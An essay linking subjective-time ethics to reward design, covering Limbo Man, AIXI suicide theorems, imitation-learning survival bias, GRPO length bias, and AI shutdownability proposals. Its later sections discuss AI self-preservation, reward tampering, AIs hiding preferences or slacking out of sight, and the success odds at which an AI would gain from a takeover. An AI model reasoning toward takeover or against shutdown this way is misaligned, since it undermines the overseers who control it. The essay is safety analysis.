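According to relativity, there is no single correct way to divide time into instants that each stretch across the whole universe. *The Subject in Subjective Time* gives the example of a ladder carried through a barn at enormous speed. For one observer, the whole ladder is briefly inside with both doors shut, but for another, the ladder is too long to fit and the doors are never shut at the same time. Because we tend to picture the amount of pain as a total across such instants, relativity can seem to leave pain with no objective duration.

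But to measure how long a headache lasts, we need only the proper time of the person who has it, which is the same for every observer. The thesis also considers whether proper time is just subjective time under another name, since it too belongs to the person's own point of view. It answers that the two are different, because proper time applies in the same way to a rock, which has no experience of time.

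A traveller who measures her welfare by the clock she carries should therefore be indifferent between the spacecraft, as Conitzer recommends. This example gives us a good reason not to measure welfare in Earth time, but it can't help us decide whether to measure it by her own clock or by the number of moments she experiences.

### Two medications

Conitzer's second choice does separate them. A patient on Earth has an incurable disease that will kill her almost immediately without treatment. Either of two medications can keep her alive, but in a coma with wonderful dreams until she dies. The second keeps her alive twice as long as the first but makes her brain run at half the speed, so she has the same number of dreams with either.

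In the table, the lengths of life are invented, and the last column gives the amount of experience in years at normal speed.

| Choice | Time on Earth | Time on the person's own clock | Amount of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft 1 | 60 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| Spacecraft 2 | 100 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| First medication | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Second medication | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |

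The second medication gives the patient twice as much pleasure by her own clock, but Conitzer thinks she should be "(close to) indifferent". He has again removed the usual reasons for wanting more time. Her family and friends will never know what happened to her, so they can't visit, and nobody will find a new treatment before she dies. Real patients often have these reasons, and many would sensibly take the second medication for the chance of a cure.

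His conclusion is plausible, but he mostly reports that he can see no compelling reason to prefer either medication. Someone who counts clock time would say that longer-lasting pleasure is such a reason. To test the disagreement, suppose the second medication also removes a tenth of the dreams. It is still much better by clock time (10 × 0.9 = 9, against 5), but slightly worse by the number of moments (4.5 against 5). Many people would probably refuse to give up any dreams just to have the rest more slowly.

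*The Subject in Subjective Time* describes a more extreme choice, between a second of ordinary agony and half a second of equally intense agony in which the person lives through a million subjective years. By the clock, the second option is half as bad. The thesis rejects that option anyway, but concedes that it is hard to find a principle that explains why. Someone who counts clock time can reply that nobody can imagine a million years in half a second, so people imagine a million ordinary years of agony instead. That might weaken the intuition, but I doubt many people who understood the choice would pick the half second.

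Perhaps this choice is just a matter of taste. If what is good for people depends on what they want, a patient who wants slow dreams should have them. One reader takes roughly this position in a comment on *The Subject in Subjective Time*. They care about subjective time because of their own state, and about objective time because they want enough of it to change the world.

Mogensen rejects the comparison with preferring chocolate to vanilla. Philosophers who base welfare on what people want usually disregard wants that rest on a misunderstanding, and someone might stop caring about subjective time once they knew what it was. Similarly, the patient who wants ten years of dreams might want them only because she pictures dreaming at the normal speed. If she still wants them when she knows that she will have no extra dreams, that misunderstanding can't explain her preference.

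### The man who puts off his last year

In *Rescuing Ivan Ilych*, an essay on Tolstoy's story about a dying man, Kamm (2003) introduces Limbo Man, who would want the extra time even without extra experience. He can delay his death by spending part of his future in something like a coma. Suppose he has one good year left. He can live it now and then die, or he can be unconscious for a hundred years first and then live the same good year. He prefers to wait, so that his life won't be over so soon.

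If the year is worth 100 units, he gets 100 units either way. The coma adds a hundred years by the clock, but no experience and no reward. In the choice between medications, by contrast, the patient kept dreaming during the extra years. Discounting makes the coma look worse, because at a factor of 0.99 a year, the delayed year is worth only about 37 units today.

Most theories of why death is bad give the same result. *Severity and death* describes one theory, on which death is bad because it takes away well-being. If someone dies at 40 but would otherwise have had another 100 units of well-being by the age of 80, they lose 100 units. Limbo Man loses nothing by refusing the coma, because it would add no well-being to his life.

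According to Burri's review of Kamm's later book *Almost Over* (2024), Kamm thinks death is bad partly because we lose future goods, but also for other reasons. One of these, which she calls "Alloverism", is that death ends our existence and our conscious experience. A coma only interrupts experience, so Limbo Man can postpone the end by going into one.

Summing reward might explain Limbo Man's choice, since the total should include any comfort he gets from knowing that death is a century away. But that comfort would last only until he fell asleep, and he would wake with a year to live, just as he has now. He could make the comfort last by waking for one day every hundred years. On the first day, his death would be more than 36,000 years away, though he would still have only 365 days to live. Whether that comforted him would depend on whether he thought about the date of his death or the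 number of days he had left to live.

We could also explain Limbo Man by giving existence itself a value. But then a long enough coma, or a long enough life as an oyster that felt nothing, would be better than Haydn's whole life, which is hard to accept. The total would also no longer be a sum of *experienced* reward, because Limbo Man feels nothing in the coma.

A third explanation is that the person ranks lives by total reward and prefers a later death only when the totals are equal. This preference doesn't follow from summing reward, but it is consistent with it, since he may care about things besides how his life feels.

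### Is there any reason to wait?

Reviewing *Almost Over* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Christopher Belshaw gives two replies. The first is that people who think death is bad because of the goods we lose needn't call Limbo Man's two options equally bad, since other things are not equal. This works better for another of Kamm's cases, in which one person dies at 20 and another at 50, and each loses ten good years. In that case, the person who dies at 20 has had less good life. But Limbo Man has the same amount of good life on either option, so Belshaw would need to say what else makes the later death less bad.

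Belshaw's second reply is that Limbo Man is making a mistake, because it is better to live his last year now, among familiar things, than in a strange world a century later. If everything on Earth also stopped for that century, the world would still be familiar when he returned. But he would then have the same year he would have had anyway, a hundred years later, and nobody could detect the delay. Belshaw thinks there is no reason to want this.

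I find this convincing for the frozen world, but freezing the world may remove what Limbo Man cared about. He might want to be alive while other people's lives go on, or to see what becomes of the world, and a coma in an ordinary world could give him that. If he only wants to die at a later date, the frozen world gives him that too, and it is hard to see what he gains.

He might dread being gone forever. If time has no end, waiting doesn't change this, because he will be dead for an infinite time whether he dies next year or in the next century. He might instead dread the moment his life ends. Waiting does postpone that moment, but he won't experience the hundred years of delay.

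Limbo Man's dread may persist however good his life has been. Lang (2014), in *What does Ivan Ilyich need to be rescued from?*, argues that thinking about the quality of our lives gives us no obvious way to come to terms with death. That would explain why the promise of one more good year doesn't satisfy him, but not why he should want the year later, because he will have to come to terms with death then too.

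We could find out how much he cares about the delay by asking how much conscious life he would give up for it. If he wouldn't give up even one good day for a century in a coma, the later date only breaks ties, and his choices never conflict with the sum. If he would give up a month, he could repeat the trade until he had exchanged the whole year for 1,200 years of unconsciousness and had no conscious life left. He would presumably stop before that, since he wanted to put off the end of his life in order to have some of it still to come.

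## Artificial agents that receive a reward at every step

Limbo Man wants his life to end later even if the delay adds nothing to it. An artificial agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such preference unless its designer builds one in. Its choice to prolong or end its run depends on the rewards it expects, and often only on whether they are positive or negative.

At each step, the agent observes something, acts and receives a reward. Training favours actions that bring a larger total reward. An episode is a series of steps from a starting point to an end, such as one game or one attempt to cross a room. The agent receives no more reward after the episode ends, so ending it immediately is worth 0.

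Suppose an agent can stop now or take ten more steps that each bring a reward of 0.6. Continuing is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6, so it continues. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, each step brings −0.4 and the ten steps are worth −4, so the agent stops. A discount factor of 0.99 per step changes the totals to about 5.7 and −3.8, but the agent makes the same choice in each case.

These rewards are training signals, and the agent need not feel them. When researchers write that an agent "seeks death", they mean that an action that ends its run has the highest expected total reward.

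### When the observations stop

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved how the sign of the reward affects AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what very capable agents might do. At each step, the environment sends the agent a percept, consisting of an observation and a reward. The paper defines death as the end of percepts. The agent chooses each action after receiving a percept, so if the next percept never comes, it never acts again.

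AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret this gap, which theorists had treated as a technicality, as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. For example, an agent might expect a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and a reward of 0.2 with probability 0.3. The missing probability of 0.2 is its estimated chance of dying, and it adds nothing to the expected reward for the step, which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.56.

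An agent that dies adds nothing more to its total reward, and neither does an agent that survives but receives a reward of 0 forever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two cases are equivalent. For any environment in which percepts can stop, as they do at death, they construct another in which the agent enters a permanent state with zero reward, and every way of behaving has the same value in both environments. The agent therefore treats death as worth exactly 0, even though its programmers never specified that value.

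Two theorems follow for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. Both assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value.

- If rewards are never negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. Death is worth 0, and some other action is worth more.
- If rewards are always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever it has one. Death is still worth 0, and everything else is worth less.

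The agent may still risk death under the first theorem. If one action safely brings a total reward of 4, and another is equally likely to bring a total of 10 or death with a total of 0, the agent takes the gamble because its expected total is 5.

Under this definition, switching an agent off for a while doesn't kill it. If someone pauses it for a thousand years and then restarts it, the next percept arrives as the next step, so the sum of rewards has no term for the wait.

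### Why subtracting a constant usually changes nothing

Researchers normally expect an agent to behave the same way if they add a constant to every reward. This is right when the agent's options all last equally long, or when they all go on forever with the same discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the total for every endless option by 100, so their ranking doesn't change.

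Death breaks this rule because it shortens the sum. The table compares two ways of spending the next ten steps with stopping immediately.

| Option | Original rewards | 1 subtracted from every reward | 1 also subtracted for each step after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.6 | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Ten steps at 0.3 | 3 | −7 | −7 |
| Stop now | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The two ten-step options keep the same order in every column. Stopping moves from last place to first in the middle column because it has no steps, so nothing is subtracted from its total. In the right-hand column, the designer gives the state after stopping its own reward and shifts that reward along with the others, which restores the original ranking.

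The same thing happens to an agent that only risks death. In the earlier example, subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the expected value of the step from 0.56 to −0.24. The drop equals the agent's 0.8 chance of surviving the step. A constant penalty therefore reduces the value of safe actions more than the value of dangerous ones. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number has no such effect, since 0 stays at 0 and nothing else changes sign.

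Martin and colleagues suggest that a designer could use this as a safety measure. If rewards run from −1 to 0, death is the best outcome available, so an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it became more dangerous. Nobody would have to write down in advance which behaviour should trigger the shutdown. They call the proposal tentative and admit that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk in itself. Giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge too. They also warn that agents people can actually build may behave differently from AIXI. (A more recent idea is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run.)

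### An agent that has only ever survived

The two theorems concern an agent that knows its environment. AIXI has to learn about its environment from experience, which never includes its own death.

Suppose an agent thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to have a 10% chance of killing it at every step. The chance of surviving 20 steps in the dangerous world is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so if the agent survives that long, its belief that it is in danger falls from 50% to about 11%. If the world is in fact dangerous, each step the agent survives makes it more confident, wrongly, that it is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying as it continues on its actual path tends to zero, whatever the true danger.

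AIXI can become sure that it will live forever and still believe that some actions would kill it. In the paper's example, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it gets no evidence about whether the jump would be fatal and may go on believing that it would. It is sure that it will live forever only because it expects to keep choosing the safe action.

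This also weakens the proposed safety measure. If an agent with negative rewards kept surviving a risky way of ending itself, it would come to expect the next attempt to fail too.

### Imitators that go round in circles

Engineers later observed both effects in small experiments. In *generative adversarial imitation learning*, an agent learns to copy an expert without access to the expert's rewards. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that each action came from the expert. The agent's reward rises with D, so it earns more when the discriminator can't distinguish its actions from the expert's.

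Two formulas for this reward were common. The first, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while the second, log D, is never positive. When the discriminator can't tell the difference and D is 0.5, they give about +0.3 and −0.3 per step, using logarithms to base 10. Both rise with D, but they differ in whether they favour ending an episode, because the software gave no reward after the end, which made ending worth 0.

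*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows this effect in a world with three states. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. With the positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.3 for the first move, 0.477 for the second, and nearly 0 for going back from the second state to the first, which the expert never does. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77. An agent that goes back once before finishing collects the 0.3 twice and gets about 1.06, so it earns more imitation reward than an agent that copies the expert exactly.

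In another test, they fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing about the expert. The task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward and the episode ends if it gets into a bad position. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score just by learning to keep the episode going, and it did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. On tasks that a simulated robot arm had to finish quickly, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

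Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the discriminator also assign a reward to the state after the episode ends. If the expert finishes early, being finished looks like expert behaviour and earns a reward. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks.

### Imitators that open the wrong door

An agent with negative rewards has the opposite problem when an episode can end in more than one way. Suppose the expert takes ten steps to reach the correct door, and a wrong door four steps away also ends the episode. At −0.3 a step, the agent gets a higher total reward by going to the wrong door (−1.2) than the correct one (−3).

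Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested both biases in five small grid worlds:

- In Empty, the agent walks to a goal.
- In DoorKey, it first has to pick up a key and unlock a door.
- In GoToDoor, there are four doors and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success.
- In RedBlueDoors, it should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode either way.
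- In DistShift, it has to reach a goal without touching lava, which also ends the episode.

The agents learned from 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. Jena and colleagues trained each type of agent three times and tested it on 20 episodes each time. The table gives the share of episodes in which each type completed the task.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
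|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Same negative number every step | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the end state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The agent with always-positive rewards almost never finished the task, and its episodes ran to the time limit in all five worlds. The agent with always-negative rewards ended GoToDoor episodes sooner than the neutral agent but was less likely to have opened the red door.

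The middle row shows the effect of the sign alone, because those agents learned nothing from the expert. They solved Empty every time, since reaching the goal is the only way to stop. They never succeeded in RedBlueDoors, because going straight to the blue door is a quicker way to stop.

The neutral reward in the last row is log D − log(1 − D), the sum of the two older formulas. It is positive when an action looks like the expert's, negative when it doesn't, and 0 when D is 0.5. Jena and colleagues explain why this should work by imagining a perfect discriminator. Suppose the expert's route takes ten steps and the discount factor is 0.99. With a reward of 1 for each expert action and 0 for any other, the expert's route earns 9.6, while an agent that stays just short of the goal and alternates between right and wrong actions forever earns 54. With a reward of −1 for wrong actions instead,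 the loop earns only 8.2, because each wrong step cancels a right one. Ending the episode with a wrong final action earns 7.7, so copying the expert is best.

The evidence that the neutral reward works better than the always-negative one is fairly weak, because it comes from three training runs with gaps of 4 to 12 percentage points. The failure of always-positive rewards is much clearer. Jena and colleagues got the low scores for a learned end-state reward from their own version of Kostrikov's method, which used a different learning algorithm. But they had a plausible reason to expect poor results, because the method rewards the agent for being finished whether the ending is good or bad.

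### One algorithm, two opposite biases

The sign of the reward can also depend on who wrote the software. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two very simple tests for this problem. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, or end the episode early by moving to a third state. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so a good imitator should keep going in the first and end the episode in the second.

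In tests of three published implementations of the same imitation algorithm, two matched the expert when the right choice was to continue, but did worse than random behaviour when it was to stop. The third did the reverse. A researcher who ran only the test that suited an implementation's bias would conclude that it worked very well.

Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns rewards from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The clips were all the same length and every step in them had the same reward, so no clip was better than another. The comparisons therefore contained no information about whether a longer episode was good or bad. The agent kept the random rewards it started with, and its performance ranged from random to perfect.

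### Where a positive reward helps

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six standard robot-control tasks and reached a different conclusion. The always-positive formula worked on all six tasks, while the neutral one failed on three and did poorly on a fourth. The table shows scores with five expert demonstrations, where a score of about 1 matches the expert. Its second column is based on how the standard versions of these tasks work.

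| Task | Can an episode end early? | Always positive | Always negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Yes | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Reacher | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Wang suggests that the bias towards survival may be less widespread than people thought. But in the first four tasks, the episode ends early mainly when the robot falls, so an agent that keeps the episode going is already doing part of what the expert does. In the last two tasks, all episodes are the same length and all three formulas do equally well, as expected from the argument about subtracting a constant. We therefore can't tell from these tasks whether positive rewards do harm when the goal is to finish.

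The neutral formula also fails, and Kostrikov and colleagues had warned about its use in an earlier imitation method. At the start of training, the agent behaves nothing like the expert, so the discriminator easily distinguishes the two. If D is 0.1, the reward is about −0.95 a step, and the agent learns to end the episode before it has learned to imitate the expert. A formula that can give positive or negative rewards is neutral only if the rewards the agent actually receives are balanced too.

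Making every reward positive doesn't guarantee that an agent learns well either. One of Wang's reward formulas always gave between 1 and about 2.7 per step, and the agent trained with it failed on Ant and did badly on Walker2d. Wang attributes this to even very poor imitation earning at least 1 per step, which seems to have disrupted early learning.

### Ten steps a second or a hundred

An agent that acts more often also receives more rewards. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) distinguishes algorithmic time, which counts steps, from physical time, which counts seconds. A run of k steps, each lasting δt seconds, takes k × δt seconds. Designers usually write rewards and discount factors per step, so changing the step rate of a robot or a simulation can change what the agent is trained to do.

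As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ takes account of about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, and rewards much later than that hardly affect its choices. When γ is 0.99, this horizon is 100 steps, which is about ten seconds for an agent that takes 10 steps a second and about one second for an agent that takes 100.

Tallec and colleagues correct for this by adjusting both the discount factor and the reward to the length of a step. If γ and r are the discount factor and the reward for one second, a step of δt seconds should have a discount factor of γ^δt and a reward of r × δt. If an agent goes from 10 to 100 steps a second, the reward per step should fall to a tenth of what it was, and the discount factor per step should rise from 0.99 to about 0.999 (the tenth root of 0.99).

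| | 10 steps a second, factor 0.99, reward 1 | 100 steps a second, factor 0.99, reward 1 | 100 steps a second, factor 0.999, reward 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for one hour, without discounting | 36,000 | 360,000 | 36,000 |
| Total for the first second, with discounting | 9.6 | 63 | 9.5 |
| Total for one hour, with discounting | 100 | 100 | About 100 |
| Horizon | 10 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
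| Weight of a reward ten seconds away | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

Suppose an agent doesn't discount future rewards and can expect an hour of positive rewards. Running faster fits more steps into that hour. This increases its total reward if the reward per step stays the same, but not if the reward shrinks in proportion to the step's duration, because the total then depends on clock time rather than the number of steps.

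Discounting per step removes most of that gain. The fast agent in the middle column collects far more in the first second, but its total for the hour is the same as the slow agent's, because it discounts the later seconds ten times as quickly. This can reverse its choices. Offered a reward of 1 now or a single reward of 5 in ten seconds, the slow agent waits, because the later reward is worth about 1.8 to it. To the fast agent the later reward is worth 0.0002, so it takes the 1. A designer who wanted quicker reactions would also have made the agent extremely short-sighted. (A one-off reward of this kind should not shrink with the step, unlike one that the agent earns continuously.)

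An agent may still fail to learn after the numbers are corrected. Many agents choose by estimating the total reward that would follow each possible action. Suppose that total is about 100 and steering the wrong way loses 10 a second. One wrong step lowers the total by 1 at 10 steps a second but by only 0.1 at 100 steps a second, so a small error in the estimates can hide the difference between actions. Tallec and colleagues prove that this difference vanishes as steps become infinitely short. They built an agent that learns the differences between actions separately, scaled up to allow for the short steps. It worked well at different step rates on three of five simulated control tasks. On the fourth, random variation hid any pattern, and on the fifth, Half-Cheetah, its results still depended on the step rate.

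### Why language models' answers grew longer

Length has become a practical question again in training large language models. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token counts as a step. In training on mathematics, a program typically checks the finished answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Individual tokens get no reward, so a long right answer has the same total as a short one and the bias towards survival doesn't arise. Length still affects training through the way the method spreads that one reward over the tokens.

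The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, and the model's answers grew steadily longer during training. Many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason and to check its own work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth may come from the arithmetic of the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

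In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers, and the two right ones get a reward of 1 and the two wrong ones get 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also divides each answer's effect by its length.

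| Answer | Score | Effect on each token, divided by length | Effect on each token, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +1 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +1 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −1 |

Dividing by length rewards each token more in short right answers than in long ones, and penalizes each token less in long wrong answers than in short ones. So the model learns to keep right answers short and make wrong answers longer. Judging experience by its average has a similar flaw, since adding milder pain to severe pain improves the average.

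Liu and colleagues propose a version called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. (Without the division by the standard deviation, the right-hand column would show +0.5 and −0.5.) They report that it stops wrong answers from getting steadily longer, while the model reasons about as well as before. They also found that the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" even before this training. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when it did. Longer answers may still be useful, but their growth is poor evidence of better reasoning.

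Several popular open-source programs for PPO, an older training method, also divided by length, although PPO's published formula adds up the tokens without dividing. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from an earlier stage of training, in which every piece of text has the same length. Sums and averages differ only by a constant in that stage, but the choice between them matters once the model decides how long its answer will be.

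Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, blame an earlier step, in which the method gives every token in an answer the same credit. A token that solves the problem gets no more than one that repeats the question. They argue that this, together with the scaling by length, encourages wordy answers, and that penalties for length don't address the cause. In their view, the whole answer is in effect a single action rather than a series of decisions with consequences, because each token is just added to the text and the only reward comes at the end. They support this with tests on school mathematics and number puzzles, in which repeatedly training a model on its own answers, sorted into right and wrong, worked about as well as GRPO.

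If the whole answer is one action, it receives reward only once, whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000. That fits the way the reward works but doesn't by itself explain why answers grow longer. Equal credit doesn't inherently favor any length, while dividing by length favors shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. The more specific explanation from Liu and colleagues therefore seems stronger, at least for wrong answers.

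Correcting the length bias doesn't change every result. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training only on right answers with training only on wrong answers. Under ordinary GRPO, training on right answers favours shorter answers and training on wrong answers favours longer ones, so length might have explained the difference in the models' performance. But the pattern in performance stayed the same with the corrected method.

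Other researchers deliberately make the reward depend on answer length. *RPO* (2026) describes a faster way to train reasoning models and tests it on two models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models were more accurate than with GRPO or a related method, DAPO, when training included an added reward based on how an answer's length compared with others in its group. Without the length reward, accuracy sometimes fell.

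A reward that depends on length brings back the problem of the sign. Suppose a designer gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts 0.001 for every token. A right answer of 1,500 tokens then scores −0.5, while a wrong guess of ten tokens scores −0.01. On any problem that needs more than about 1,000 tokens, training would favour the guess, much as negative rewards favoured the nearest door. But the model doesn't receive these scores while it writes, because a separate program calculates them after the answer is finished. Once training is over, the model writes answers without any reward.

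## Two proposals for what an AI should want about its own duration

If an AI added up its own reward without limit and expected that reward to stay above zero, it would have a strong reason to stop people from switching it off. If it counted time in steps, it would also want to run faster. Making every reward negative replaces these problems with another, because it leads some agents to end their own runs.

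Two proposals are meant to give an AI little stake in how long it runs. One is to give it wants that take few resources to satisfy. The other is to train it to have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one.

### If an AI could set its own reward

An AI that could rewrite its own reward signal might set it to the maximum and leave it there. People disagree about whether such an AI would care how long the reward lasted. Some expect it to protect itself, because anyone who switched it off would end the reward. Others doubt that pursuing reward automatically brings a drive to survive. For example, if pressing a button only stops an itch, the agent pressing it needn't want to exist for longer, because it would also have no itch if it didn't exist.

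The answer depends on exactly what the AI wants. Suppose the highest reward it can set is 1 per step. If it wants the largest total, each further step adds 1, so it has a strong reason to guard the computer it runs on. If it only wants the signal to be at 1 now, it already has what it wants. If the highest possible setting is 0, as with the itch, further steps add nothing even to a total. And if it wants a high number in the memory that stores the total, it can write in the largest number that fits, and running longer won't raise it.

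So being able to set its own reward doesn't by itself make an AI want to run forever. But it is hard to guarantee which of these desires training will produce.

### Wants that cost little to satisfy

Training can leave an AI with wants that nobody intended, such as wanting a high score from whatever program grades its work. The AI safety organization Redwood Research argues in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* that developers should satisfy such wants when doing so takes few resources, provided they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. Redwood compares these wants to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if it were the only way to eat, so stable societies make sure that people can eat without doing either.

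Suppose an AI wants a reward of 1 for each task and has no use for more. Its developers promise to give it 1 every time unless they catch it undermining their control, with a small bonus for good work. If the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they will keep the promise, cooperating is worth about 0.9. Seizing control can't bring more than 1, so it is worth trying only if the chance of success is above about 90%. If the AI could use a reward of 1,000, it would attempt a takeover with even a 1% chance of success, because the attempt would be worth 10.

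Redwood suggests finding out what an AI wants by offering it real choices between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome it wants most. Developers adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent, then give it that payment whenever it cooperates. In two trials, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences, though in one it reluctantly chose an option that included a $50 donation to charity. Two trials show very little, but they illustrate what Redwood considers the biggest obstacle, which is that an AI may hide what it wants because it expects people to disapprove or doesn't believe anyone will provide it.

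The cap on reward also has to apply to the quantity the AI cares about. An AI that cares only about its reward for the current task has no reason to care how many tasks follow. But if an AI adds up its rewards, a limit of 1 per task still lets it collect 1,000 from 1,000 tasks, and it always has a reason to want another. Redwood's procedure assumes that the AI wants things for one task at a time. It doesn't work for an AI that wants people to store it permanently, because developers can't grant that wish for one task and withdraw it for the next.

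### Short-sighted reward or a cube on a desk

Some people would go further and train cheap wants into an AI on purpose. The obvious candidate is short-sighted reward, meaning reward for the current task only. In online discussion of the idea, one person asked why it should be reward at all, and suggested that the AI could want a tungsten cube to stay on the desk of a company's chief executive. Its utility, or the amount of value it assigns to a future, would be

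∫ e^(−0.231t) × C(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

Here t is time in years, and C(t) is 1 while the cube is on the desk and 0 otherwise. The weight e^(−0.231t) falls by about 21% a year and halves every three years, because 0.231 is approximately ln(2)/3.

If the cube stays on the desk forever, the total is 1 ÷ 0.231, or about 4.33. The first three years contribute (1 − ½) ÷ 0.231, or about 2.16, which is half. The next three years contribute a quarter, and all later years together contribute the remaining quarter. The proposal assumes the AI will be in use for the first three years, so during that time developers can supply half of everything it could want.

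We can work out how patient this makes the AI. Suppose developers will keep the cube in place for a certain number of years and then remove it. If the AI seizes control, the cube stays forever, and if it tries and fails, the developers remove the cube at once.

| Years the developers keep the cube there | Share of the highest possible utility | The AI gains from a takeover only if its chance of success is above |
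|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 99% | 99% |

Without the discount, keeping the cube forever would have infinite value, and the AI would gamble on a takeover at any odds above zero.

The cube has some advantages over reward. Developers can leave it on a desk without affecting how they train or use the AI, whereas handing out reward might change the AI's behaviour. What counts as success is also clearer. An AI that wants reward for itself needs to be running to receive it, but the cube can sit on the desk whether or not the AI is running, so an AI that wants the cube there has no reason to value its own survival except as a way to protect the cube.

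The main argument for making AIs want reward is that training will probably do so anyway. Adding a desire for a cube would then leave developers with two desires to satisfy, and strengthening the desire for reward may be easier than creating one for a cube. The person who suggested the cube thought this argument was probably decisive, but wanted a clearer idea of what would go wrong with the cube.

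### What the AI wants after that

Even if one of an AI's wants can be fully satisfied, it may have another, more dangerous one that can't. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that people want only so much oxygen but can want to improve the world without limit, so the two wants together have no limit. Similarly, suppose an AI gets at most 1 from the cube and 0.001 from each factory it controls. Once the cube is safe, the AI still gains from each additional factory, however many it already controls.

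Redwood accepts that if 90% of an AI's motivation takes few resources to satisfy and the other 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the first part leaves the desire for power to direct its behaviour. Redwood replies that the satisfied part still restrains the AI, because developers would stop providing what satisfies it if they caught the AI trying to take control. This is reasonable while developers have a good chance of catching the AI, but it fails for an AI that is almost certain it can take control. Redwood doesn't claim that the method would work on AIs vastly more powerful than people.

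A satisfied AI might also try less hard, since it gets nearly full reward whatever it does. In Redwood's analogy, a hungry dog works harder for food while the trainer is watching, but is less helpful if it can find a spilled bag of food out of the trainer's sight. Satisfying the AI is therefore most attractive for work that people can't check, such as difficult safety research, where an AI that badly wants a high score might produce something that only looks good. The small bonus for good work is meant to preserve some effort, and Redwood thinks developers can test whether it does.

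### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a different kind of agent, one with "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is a whole run, from the start until someone shuts the agent down. The agent can prefer one run to another of the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths.

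"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first over the second. It lacks a preference between them if it sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

Suppose an agent can collect one or two coins in a short run, or three in a long run. It always chooses two coins over one when both runs are short, but chooses at random between the long run and either short run. Choosing at random doesn't mean that it considers the runs equally good. If it considered the long run as good as each short run, it would also consider the short runs as good as each other, and would not always choose two coins over one.

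No way of assigning one number to each run can describe these preferences, so the agent can't be ranking all its runs by total or average reward. It has one ranking for short runs and another for long runs, so it can try to do well in any run without wanting the run to be longer.

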